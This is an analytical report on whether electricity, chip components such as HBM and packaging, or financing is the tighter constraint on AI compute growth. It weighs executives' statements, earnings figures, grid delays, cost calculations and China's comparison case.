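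Training a model across multiple sites was still uncommon in mid-2026, when Epoch AI said it had been demonstrated only at smaller scales than the largest clusters. That fits Epoch's rough estimate of 40 MW for the cluster that trained Gemini 2.5, much less than Grok 3's 150 MW. No company appears to have confirmed a gigawatt-scale run across distant sites. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that the largest runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, far more than any single site should have by then, so a company may have to attempt one soon if that prediction is right.

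### Inference, experiments and reinforcement learning

Much of an AI company's computing doesn't need one large cluster. Inference can run wherever a complete copy of the model fits, and researchers can run many smaller experiments at different sites. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training in 2024, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on computing for research. Google used 60% of its machine-learning energy for inference over the three years before 2022. These figures are old, and nobody outside the companies knows the current split.

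Training is also becoming easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the results. Separate sites can generate those attempts without exchanging gradients, though they need updated copies of the model from time to time. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a 10 GW cluster to go to reinforcement learning and to producing artificial training data. It based its example on ordinary training because that is the hardest to split.

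A company with 5 GW of capacity that divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024 would use 2.5 GW for training, probably for several models. It could put the other 2.5 GW at smaller sites wherever the grid had spare capacity. Using several sites can avoid a congested line or a slow local utility. It helps much less if the whole region is short of power plants, because the company still needs 5 GW in total.

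## What is the evidence that electricity limits AI compute?

A binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the input whose shortage sets the pace. More of it would raise output at once, and more of the other inputs would not. An accelerator needs both power and a place in a finished building, so the number a company can run is the smallest of three quantities:

Running chips = min(chips owned, power available ÷ power per chip, places in finished buildings)

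By Epoch AI's ratios, one gigawatt of facility power supports about 328,000 accelerators. A company with one gigawatt and 400,000 accelerators would have to leave 72,000 idle. Another 100 MW would let it run 32,800 of those, while buying another 100,000 chips would not increase the number it could run. If the company owned only 300,000 accelerators, it would need more chips, not more power, to increase its compute.

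A company that expects to be short of power next year will order fewer chips, so power can limit its growth without leaving any chips idle. Idle chips are therefore a poor test, on their own, of whether electricity limits compute. Each of the usual signs of a power shortage can also have another cause.

| Sign of a power shortage | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| Chips wait for powered buildings | Late construction; missing cooling or network equipment |
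| Buyers pay more for sites with power | Good fibre links; permits already granted |
| Data centres open late | Too few electricians; late transformers; local opposition |
| New designs do more computing per watt | Lower electricity bills; less heat in crowded racks |

### Delays, ceilings and scale

A power shortage can delay growth without stopping it. Suppose a company's capacity would double every year if grid connections were immediate. With a constant two-year wait, capacity would still double every year, but it would always be a quarter of what it would have been without the wait. If the wait grew by three months each year, capacity would grow by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, each year. Growth would stop only if the wait lengthened by a year every year.

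Electricity limits the world's AI compute only if buyers run out of usable sites everywhere. A full transmission line limits one site, but the owner may be able to build elsewhere. One company can run out of powered buildings while a competitor has some to spare. If a whole country is short of power, companies can install their chips abroad.

### The case for electricity

CSIS argued in early 2025 that electricity was already the tightest constraint on American computing. It said the country's power plants could deliver no more at peak hours than in 2010. It also said developers care most about "speed-to-power", the time a site takes to get electricity, and will pay more or move further away to shorten it. For example, xAI rented gas generators in Memphis that cost far more to run than a large power station. Developers of training sites, which don't need to be near users, have moved into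 states such as Louisiana and Mississippi. CSIS says even advanced chips are a secondary concern, because the largest cloud companies can't power the ones they have.

CSIS gives no number for the claim about unpowered chips, which would otherwise be strong evidence. The evidence on developers' behaviour is better, although it mainly shows that power was scarce where they wanted to build. CSIS's demand forecast also looks high. It expects more than 80 GW of American data centre capacity by 2030, which could use over 800 TWh a year, an average of 91 GW. Those figures are hard to reconcile unless the 80 GW counts only the computing equipment's power and almost all of it runs all the time. The Berkeley team's newer central estimate is 649 TWh. OpenAI, which would benefit from faster connections, funded the CSIS paper.

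A second paper, CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, argues that power supply now sets the upper bound on how quickly companies can add AI compute. Its "law" can be written as

Tokens per second = power in watts × tokens per joule

This is true of any data centre, even one with power to spare, so it isn't evidence that power is scarce. The paper also cites ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips and warned investors in 2024 that energy use could limit AI training. ASML has a commercial reason to say so, because its machines help chipmakers produce more efficient chips.

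Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It drew on outside forecasts, including 56 GW of American IT power from SemiAnalysis and 117 GW worldwide from RAND, a research institute. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data centre power use, so its share of RAND's figure would be a little under 60 GW. Anthropic also reasoned from its own plans that if four or five companies each need a 5 GW data centre to train their best model, training takes 20 to 25 GW, and inference should need roughly as much or more.

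These are forecasts of demand. RAND's forecast extrapolates from chip production, so it assumes the chips will exist and calculates how much power they would need. It therefore can't show whether power or chips will run out first.

Growth so far is compatible with Anthropic's figure. The rough estimate for the world's AI data centres in November 2026 is 44 GW. If the United States has half of that, about 22 GW, reaching 50 GW by the end of 2028 would take growth of about 48% a year. The world total appears to have grown by about that much in the past eleven months, although the two estimates of that total use different methods and have wide margins of error.

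The best general argument that electricity is the bottleneck comes from Anthropic's evidence on lead times, which doesn't depend on counts of idle chips. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data centre to take up to two years to build. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, and power plants typically wait four to six years for approval to connect. When demand rises faster than planners expected, the slowest input is likely to run short first.

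Anthropic expected infrastructure to start significantly limiting American AI around 2028, three years later than CSIS did. CSIS considers the engineering manageable and blames delays on slow planning and permits. It notes that American electricity consumption grew by about 800 TWh between 1982 and 1991, and that companies built over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005.

Both organisations wanted policy changes. Anthropic asked the government to lease federal land for data centres, speed up environmental reviews and, if national security required it, force utilities to connect particular projects. These requests gave it a reason to stress obstacles that officials could remove. But utilities, grid operators and regulators describe many of the same delays, and they don't all share Anthropic's interests.

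### Chief executives on power

Works in Progress quotes three chief executives on energy as a limit on AI. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expects every future data centre to be "power-limited". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says the company would build larger training clusters if it could get the energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that the abundance of AI would depend on the abundance of energy.

Zuckerberg's statement is the most informative because it describes something Meta would do differently with more power. Huang's is also a sales argument, since a customer with a fixed power supply has a strong reason to replace old chips with NVIDIA's latest, which do more computing per watt. Altman was speaking to legislators who could help OpenAI get more electricity.

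The most quoted statement comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on the BG2 podcast episode *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, recorded the day after Microsoft's earnings call of 29 October 2025. The host had asked whether the industry might soon have too much computing capacity. TechRadar reported Nadella's answer as an admission that Microsoft had a stock of chips it couldn't plug in.

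Nadella replied that the biggest problem was power and finishing buildings near it quickly enough. A company that failed to do so, Nadella said, "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". TechRadar kept the "may" in its headline but left it out of the article. Nadella then said "that is my problem today", but explained that the problem was a lack of "warm shells", not a shortage of chips. A warm shell is a finished building with power and cooling, ready for computers.

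The remark is good evidence that Microsoft had more trouble getting powered buildings than chips in late 2025. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft had many idle chips, since Nadella gave no number. He also didn't mention a shortage of power plants. A building can lack power because the grid has no spare capacity, a transformer is late or the electricians haven't finished.

### What Microsoft and Amazon told investors

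Earnings calls are more reliable than podcasts, because a company that misleads its shareholders risks being sued. But they are vaguer, because companies often describe a shortage of "capacity". In October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, used the word to cover power, data centres and chips, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. A company with plenty of electricity can therefore still be "capacity constrained".

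In that call, Jassy said of the industry as a whole that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might move to chips at some point, according to The Stack. Amazon also said it was "not constrained in any way in buying Nvidia", according to Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*. Together with Nadella's remark, these statements suggest that a shortage of powered buildings limited two of the largest buyers more than a shortage of chips did in late 2025.

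Microsoft's explanation for its capacity shortage changed in 2026. Foley (2025) reported in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* that the company expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026. By April 2026, Microsoft had extended that to at least the end of the year. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that some of the work to ease the shortage was bringing capacity online, but much of it was installing processors and storage. Higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft then planned to spend in 2026.

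Microsoft was still adding power quickly. Microsoft (2026) reported nearly one gigawatt of new capacity for the last quarter of 2025. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported another gigawatt for the second quarter of 2026 and said it was on track to roughly double its total in two years, or about 41% growth a year. Over the year to June, the company also nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use in its largest regions. If many chips had been waiting for powered buildings throughout that year, the time should have risen. But the figure wouldn't count chips that Microsoft stored elsewhere or asked suppliers to deliver later.

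Amazon also said it couldn't meet demand, even after adding 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and selling it as fast as it could install it. In July 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the shortage would probably last through 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, which also reports that higher component prices had added $20 billion to planned spending. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* quotes him as saying Amazon was still on track to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 37% in the second quarter, its fastest growth in 18 quarters, according to Fortune (2026).

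Amazon and Microsoft are still growing, and both are keeping to plans to double their capacity in two years, but they may have chosen those plans because they couldn't get more power. Unmet demand doesn't show whether electricity is the limit either, because demand for computing depends on its price, as Altman pointed out on the same podcast as Nadella. Any company can have more customers than it can serve if it keeps prices low enough.

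Microsoft's latest results include a possible sign that some data centres are being finished late. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that revenue from Azure, the company's cloud computing platform, grew 48% despite delays from some outside providers. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, against a forecast of more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). The company records the full value of some leased data centres when the lease starts, so a landlord's delay could explain part of the gap, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the landlord was waiting for electricity.

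*微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three quarters of that spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The share was about two thirds in the previous quarter. Higher memory prices probably account for some of the rise, but a company with many chips it couldn't power would have little reason to spend more on them.

### Empty buildings and late projects

Finished buildings without electricity are better evidence than executives' statements. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, couldn't yet supply them. One was designed for 48 MW. The constraint was clearly the local network's ability to deliver power. But Amazon was adding 48 MW of capacity every four or five days in 2025, so a few such buildings can't show that power limits the whole industry.

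Other projects that seem to be waiting for power are delayed for different reasons. In Texas, the 17 sites that the governor's audit held up in August 2026 needed only ERCOT's approval to switch on. In New Mexico, a disputed air permit and a late gas pipeline are delaying the on-site power plant planned for Project Jupiter.

Texas also provides evidence that electricity is not the limit. In March 2026, large customers there were using only 43% of the power they were approved to draw. Some of the unused power is spare capacity, and some belongs to cryptocurrency mines, but a site short of power should use most of what it can get. Many of these customers were probably still waiting for computers, buildings or tenants.

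The number of cancelled projects is a poor guide to how much computing was lost. AEP Ohio's queue shrank by more than half after the state introduced minimum payments. The amount of electricity hadn't changed, so a power shortage can't explain the fall. A developer that gives up after a grid study may have found the upgrades too expensive, lost its customer, or received a quicker offer in another state. Only the last of these leaves total AI capacity unchanged.

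### Efficient designs

Companies are trying to get more computing from each watt, as we would expect if power were scarce. Microsoft says its main measure is now "tokens per watt per dollar", and the industry is spending heavily on 800-volt equipment that can save a few percent of a site's electricity.

This is the weakest sign that electricity limits AI compute. Microsoft's measure includes cost as well as power, and the main reason for 800 volts is to fit more chips in a rack. Chips were becoming more efficient long before grid connections became a concern. Some developers also accept designs that use more power than necessary. The Shackelford County campus in Texas, for example, uses extra electricity for cooling to save water, evidently because its developer found water harder to get, or more controversial, than another few hundred megawatts.

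### What companies pay to avoid waiting

Prices are more informative, because buyers lose money if they exaggerate. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid gas plant costs about $5 million per megawatt of IT power. Accelerators that rent for $3 an hour each earn about $12 million a year per megawatt. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, five months of rent would pay for the plant, before fuel and other running costs. Companies will therefore pay far more than the normal price for electricity to get it a year earlier.

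Buyers have also paid extra for places in the queue for gas turbines. PJM's capacity prices rose sharply and a 6.6 GW shortfall followed, which is strong evidence of a regional shortage, though slow connections for new power plants caused part of that shortage.

High prices also bring in new supply. xAI's turbines, Crusoe's order from an aircraft company and the growing use of piston engines are all examples of companies paying for power from outside the grid. These alternatives make electricity more expensive and less convenient, but they also make it less likely that electricity sets a fixed limit on AI compute. A shortage that money can't relieve quickly could still set one, and the backlog for large turbines is close to being such a shortage.

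### From one site to the world

Electricity has limited some sites, such as Colossus 1 in its first months and new projects in Northern Virginia. A company that already has customers and chips may build elsewhere or buy its own generators to avoid a long wait for power.

How much a power shortage limits a whole company depends on its alternatives. Without on-site turbines, xAI would have had very little computing in 2024 and 2025. Amazon and Microsoft have many sites across regions, so they can send chips to whichever building is ready. Even so, a shortage of powered buildings probably limited both companies in late 2025. In 2026 they talked more about components and no longer singled out power, so their statements don't show whether this is still true.

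For the United States, the evidence supports the view that waiting for grid power causes a costly delay in building AI compute. One way to estimate the effect is to count the computing that exists only because developers avoided the grid. On-site plants had a capacity of about 2 GW in mid-2026, roughly a tenth of the facility power at all the sites Epoch AI now tracks worldwide. If those developers had waited for the grid, total capacity would have been at most about 10% lower. The full effect of grid delays is larger, because this estimate excludes developers who did wait, and nobody knows how much they would have built.

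The evidence for a worldwide limit is much weaker. Anthropic reports that China added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen gigawatts in the United States. If electricity were the only limit on AI compute, China should have been able to build far more than anyone else. But American export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips, so its extra power has been of limited use. The controls also stop American companies from sending their chips wherever electricity is plentiful, so a shortage in Virginia or Texas can matter even when the world has power to spare.

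## What is the evidence that chips, memory or money are the tighter limit?

In its December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI described power as "less of a bottleneck than you think" (subtitle, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*). Ostrovsky agrees in Epoch AI's July 2026 guide, concluding that American electricity supply will probably keep up with data centres.

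The case that power is not the tighter limit rests on five premises. American power generation stopped growing because demand stopped growing. AI companies can afford to pay more for electricity. Gas turbines and solar panels can supply it quickly. Flexible data centres can use capacity the grid already has. A company that can't get enough power at one site can link several sites.

### Can American supply catch up?

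The long standstill in American power generation is weak evidence that the country no longer knows how to build power plants. If producers had been struggling to meet demand, electricity should have become more expensive, but its average price after inflation has stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000.

Flat prices are good evidence that the country had no long-standing shortage, but they don't show how quickly supply can grow when demand jumps. More recently, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Texas has also added many data centres, but its prices rose only about as much as the national average. Some observers therefore blame the eastern price rise more on the grid operator's forecasts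 than on a physical shortage.

Ostrovsky says American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current growth continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, starts from a lower forecast of 50 GW in 2030, up from 5 GW in 2025. Another tenfold rise would bring the total to 500 GW in 2035, more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, argues that AI companies need to invest far more in energy infrastructure now because it takes so long to build. This is a serious objection to relying on improvised supplies in the 2030s, but it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's view of the next few years.

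Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be operating flexibly if it were easy. Even the 76 GW of headroom in the Duke study would fall short of 100 GW, so companies would also need new power plants. Linking sites matters mainly for the largest training runs, because by 2030 such a run may need more than the 7 GW or so that the biggest American power plant can generate.

### Electricity is a small part of the bill

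The premise about cost is the strongest. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, puts the cost of OpenAI's 1.2 GW Abilene campus at well over $40 billion. Suppose the campus runs at full load all year, pays $60 per megawatt-hour for electricity and writes off $40 billion over five years:

Electricity: 1,200 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 = $0.63 billion a year

Capital: $40 billion ÷ 5 = $8 billion a year

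Electricity is then about 7% of the combined $8.63 billion cost, so doubling its price would add 7% to the total. The $40 billion seems to cover only Oracle's order of NVIDIA chips for the campus, so electricity's true share is probably smaller. Two other estimates give similar results. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. In the investor newsletter *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't*, Diamandis (2026) gives $50 billion for one gigawatt, including $35 billion for chips. The table scales both to 1.2 GW.

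| Basis | Capital cost of 1.2 GW | Capital cost per year | Effect of doubling the electricity price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | $40 billion | $8.0 billion | +7.3% |
| New Carlisle | $38 billion | $7.6 billion | +7.6% |
| Diamandis | $60 billion | $12.0 billion | +5.0% |

The calculation leaves out interest, staff and maintenance, and assumes that the buildings wear out as fast as the chips, although they last much longer. These simplifications don't change the result much. At $230 per megawatt-hour, the top of the range given earlier for new nuclear power, the Abilene total would rise by 21%. Electricity would have to cost about $760 per megawatt-hour, nearly thirteen times the assumed price, to match the cost of the capital.

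Delay is far more expensive, because the campus writes off $0.67 billion of capital a month. A company that already owned the chips would be better off paying double for electricity for a year if that let it start one month sooner. A company that hadn't yet bought the chips would lose less from a delay, because it could postpone the order.

### Waits that money can't shorten

In an interview with the energy investor Ramez Naam, Diamandis argues that energy is the bottleneck, even though it costs little, because OpenAI or Anthropic would gladly pay twice the normal price for power tomorrow. Epoch AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It agrees that AI companies would pay more, but disagrees with Diamandis about whether paying more can get them power sooner.

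Suppliers can sometimes provide power quickly. xAI rented gas turbines and started a large data centre within months. In other places, the delay comes from a permit, a pipeline or a substation that only the local utility can build. The owners of the empty buildings in Santa Clara, for example, couldn't have bought a stronger local network from a competitor. Diamandis reports that gas turbines are sold out seven years ahead, which is longer than GE Vernova's backlog implies. But even a wait until 2031 is too long for a company that wants to double its computing every year.

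Paying more can also change who waits for turbines without shortening the queue. If an AI company buys a utility's place, it gets power sooner and the utility's other customers wait. If it buys the place from another AI company, total computing may not change. Manufacturers eventually expand in response to high bids, but new factories take time to build.

Gillett takes a middle position, arguing that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty delivering it to the right places. Ostrovsky also accepts that a lack of grid connections has held AI companies back. The cost argument is therefore a convincing response to concerns that electricity will become too expensive for AI, but a much less convincing one to concerns about a delay of two or three years at a particular site.

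### Chips sold and gigawatts switched on

A more direct test is to compare the power that newly sold chips need with the power that companies bring into service. If the chips needed more power than companies added for several quarters in a row, unpowered chips would pile up.

Epoch AI's sales database lists quarterly chip sales and the chips' rated power. For the first three quarters of 2024, the table adds up the rated power and multiplies it by 2.5, Epoch AI's factor to account for the rest of the facility. By the same method, all the chips sold from 2022 to September 2024 needed about 10 GW. The last row divides the remaining 20 GW of the end-2025 total evenly among the next five quarters.

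| Period | Rated power of chips sold | Facility power needed |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 0.73 GW | 1.8 GW |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.89 GW | 2.2 GW |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1.06 GW | 2.7 GW |
| Average quarter, October 2024 to December 2025 | 1.6 GW | 3.9 GW |

Nobody appears to publish matching quarterly figures for power brought into service. Amazon and Microsoft together added about two gigawatts a quarter in late 2025, or half of the 3.9 GW. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the two sets of figures are at least of similar size. But Amazon's and Microsoft's gigawatts also supply ordinary servers, so a moderate surplus of chips could easily go unnoticed.

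Timing also makes the comparison less certain. Epoch AI often has to spread a manufacturer's sales evenly over calendar quarters because companies report on different schedules. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also allows for a delay between the date NVIDIA records a sale and the date a customer can use the chip. If companies bought 7 GW worth of chips each quarter and took three months to install them, 7 GW worth would always be idle, even with unlimited electricity.

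Growth rates allow a rougher comparison for 2026. In October, Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the power needed by each quarter's chips should grow about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). At that rate, the chips sold in 2026 would need roughly 30 GW, as much as all those sold in the previous four years.

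Amazon and Microsoft plan to increase their total power capacity by only about 41% a year. They could give AI a larger share of that capacity or rent space from others, and newer companies may be growing faster. Still, if chip sales keep growing at their current rate, power will probably become harder to find.

The projection also implies a total of about 57 GW by the end of November 2026. That is above the central estimate of 44 GW based on Epoch AI's tracked sites, but within that estimate's margin of error. Both figures depend on estimates of how many chips manufacturers have sold, so the difference between them isn't a count of idle chips.

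Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips. Slower sales wouldn't show which input was scarce, but chip prices can help identify it. A shortage of power should reduce demand for chips and lower their price, while a shortage of manufacturing capacity should raise it.

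### Processors, packaging and memory

An AI accelerator has three main inputs. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced logic dies. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the logic die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory with thousands of very fine connections.

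A shortage of logic dies, packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits the output of finished chips. NVIDIA's B200 has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If manufacturers had enough dies and packaging for a million B200s but only 7.2 million stacks of HBM, they could finish 900,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a March 2026 finding that packaging and HBM limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while logic dies did not.

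Manufacturers describe similar shortages. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its memory output for 2026. In December 2025, Micron told investors it could supply only half to two thirds of what several important customers wanted, and that it expected the market to stay tight beyond 2026. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he had asked large cloud companies whether they had enough power for the chips they were ordering. He said they replied that they had planned their power supplies years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

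The cloud companies wanted TSMC to expand, which gave them a reason to say so. But TSMC had a strong reason to check, since it would be left with expensive empty factories if its customers couldn't use the chips. It planned to invest $52 to $56 billion in 2026, considerably more than in 2025.

The shortages continued into late 2026. The International Energy Agency's November outlook names delays in grid connections alongside shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's report. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) presents the same outlook more narrowly, as evidence that the real bottleneck is the grid, not chips.

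Prices are the best evidence that components are scarce. Higher component prices raised Microsoft's planned spending for 2026 by about 15%, twice the effect of doubling the price of electricity at Abilene. If a lack of power had made the largest buyers cut their orders sharply, component prices should have fallen. Memory prices are less precise evidence than they seem, because phone and computer makers compete for the same output. Memory makers have also moved production from ordinary memory to HBM, which takes about three times as much silicon for the same capacity. This shift has made both kinds scarce.

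Despite these shortages, a company with a large enough share of packaging and memory can expand very quickly while others wait. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was about 65% more than in the second quarter, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are also faster.

Chips could also have been scarce worldwide in late 2025, when Nadella complained that Microsoft lacked powered buildings. If other companies could use their chips immediately, chips sitting idle at Microsoft would reduce the world's computing only until Microsoft found room for them or let another buyer take its place in the queue for new chips.

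### Who pays for the next gigawatt?

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of the country's GDP, and puts worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. At the costs per gigawatt for New Carlisle and in Diamandis's newsletter, $1 trillion would buy 20 to 31 GW. The chips sold in 2026 would need 30 GW, which is close to the top of that range.

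If the power needed by new chips grew another 1.8-fold in 2027, companies would have to add 54 GW, at a cost of $1.7 to $2.7 trillion. Horton's path from 50 to 500 GW between 2030 and 2035 would cost $14 to $22 trillion, or about 9 to 13% of current American GDP a year for five years. The cost of a gigawatt may change, but on these figures money would run short as well as power if growth continued for long.

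Companies have so far paid for much of the expansion from their profits, which has left them less exposed to lenders. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, the five together have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding.

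The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's products. If the developer's sales disappoint, the chipmaker can lose both its investment and a customer. The Bank also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

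Interest rates can matter more than electricity prices. On $40 billion of debt, a rise of one percentage point adds $400 million a year in interest, nearly two thirds of the Abilene campus's annual electricity bill as calculated earlier. Lenders can also stop lending within weeks if they lose confidence, whereas a shortage of transformers or memory usually develops over years.

So far, demand has supported the spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates exceed the 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity, so the two companies are probably taking a rising share of it.

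The companies that develop the leading models can keep increasing their share of AI computing for a while, because Epoch AI found that most of it probably goes to others. Once their share stops rising, their computing can keep growing at the same rate only if the whole industry builds faster. The industry already spends nearly $1 trillion a year, so Epoch AI believes that building faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

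There is little evidence that money was the tightest limit for the largest companies in 2026, as they were still selling bonds and raising their budgets. The Bank of England's warning is about what could happen if investors changed their minds, and doesn't show that a lack of finance has already stopped projects. Smaller developers are more exposed because many can't borrow until they have a customer's contract.

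### China has the power but not the chips

In contrast to the United States, China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of this, so much of it can't be relied on at peak hours. Using the percentages PJM applies to estimate how much of each plant type's capacity is reliable at peak, the new wind, solar, coal and gas plants would still count as roughly 90 to 165 GW. That is at least three times the power needed by all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China's factories and homes also need much of the new capacity, but AI would add little to that demand.

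Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, who runs a media company that covers Chinese technology, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there regarded energy as a "solved problem". A guided tour is limited evidence, but the finding fits the figures for new power plants.

Despite this advantage, the United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, describes chips as China's bottleneck and energy as America's. American and allied export controls also cover the machines that China needs to make its own advanced chips.

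Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, sold about 112,500 Ascend chips a quarter in 2024, with the combined computing power of 45,000 NVIDIA H100s. It estimates that NVIDIA sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter. The Huawei figures are rough, but even if they were off by a lot, Huawei would still be far behind.

Plentiful electricity lets China use less efficient chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B chips use about 1,130 watts to do the work of one 700-watt H100. An American company with a fixed grid connection would lose more than a third of its computing if it switched to such chips, whereas a Chinese company could make up the difference by drawing 60% more power. But Huawei would have to make nearly three 910Bs to replace each H100, and every 910B needs scarce memory and manufacturing capacity.

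China's experience is good evidence that chips can hold a country back when it has electricity to spare. It is weaker evidence about the United States. American companies can buy NVIDIA's best chips, so they can reach the limits of their power supply much sooner. They also earn far more revenue from AI than Chinese companies, so money may explain part of the sevenfold gap.
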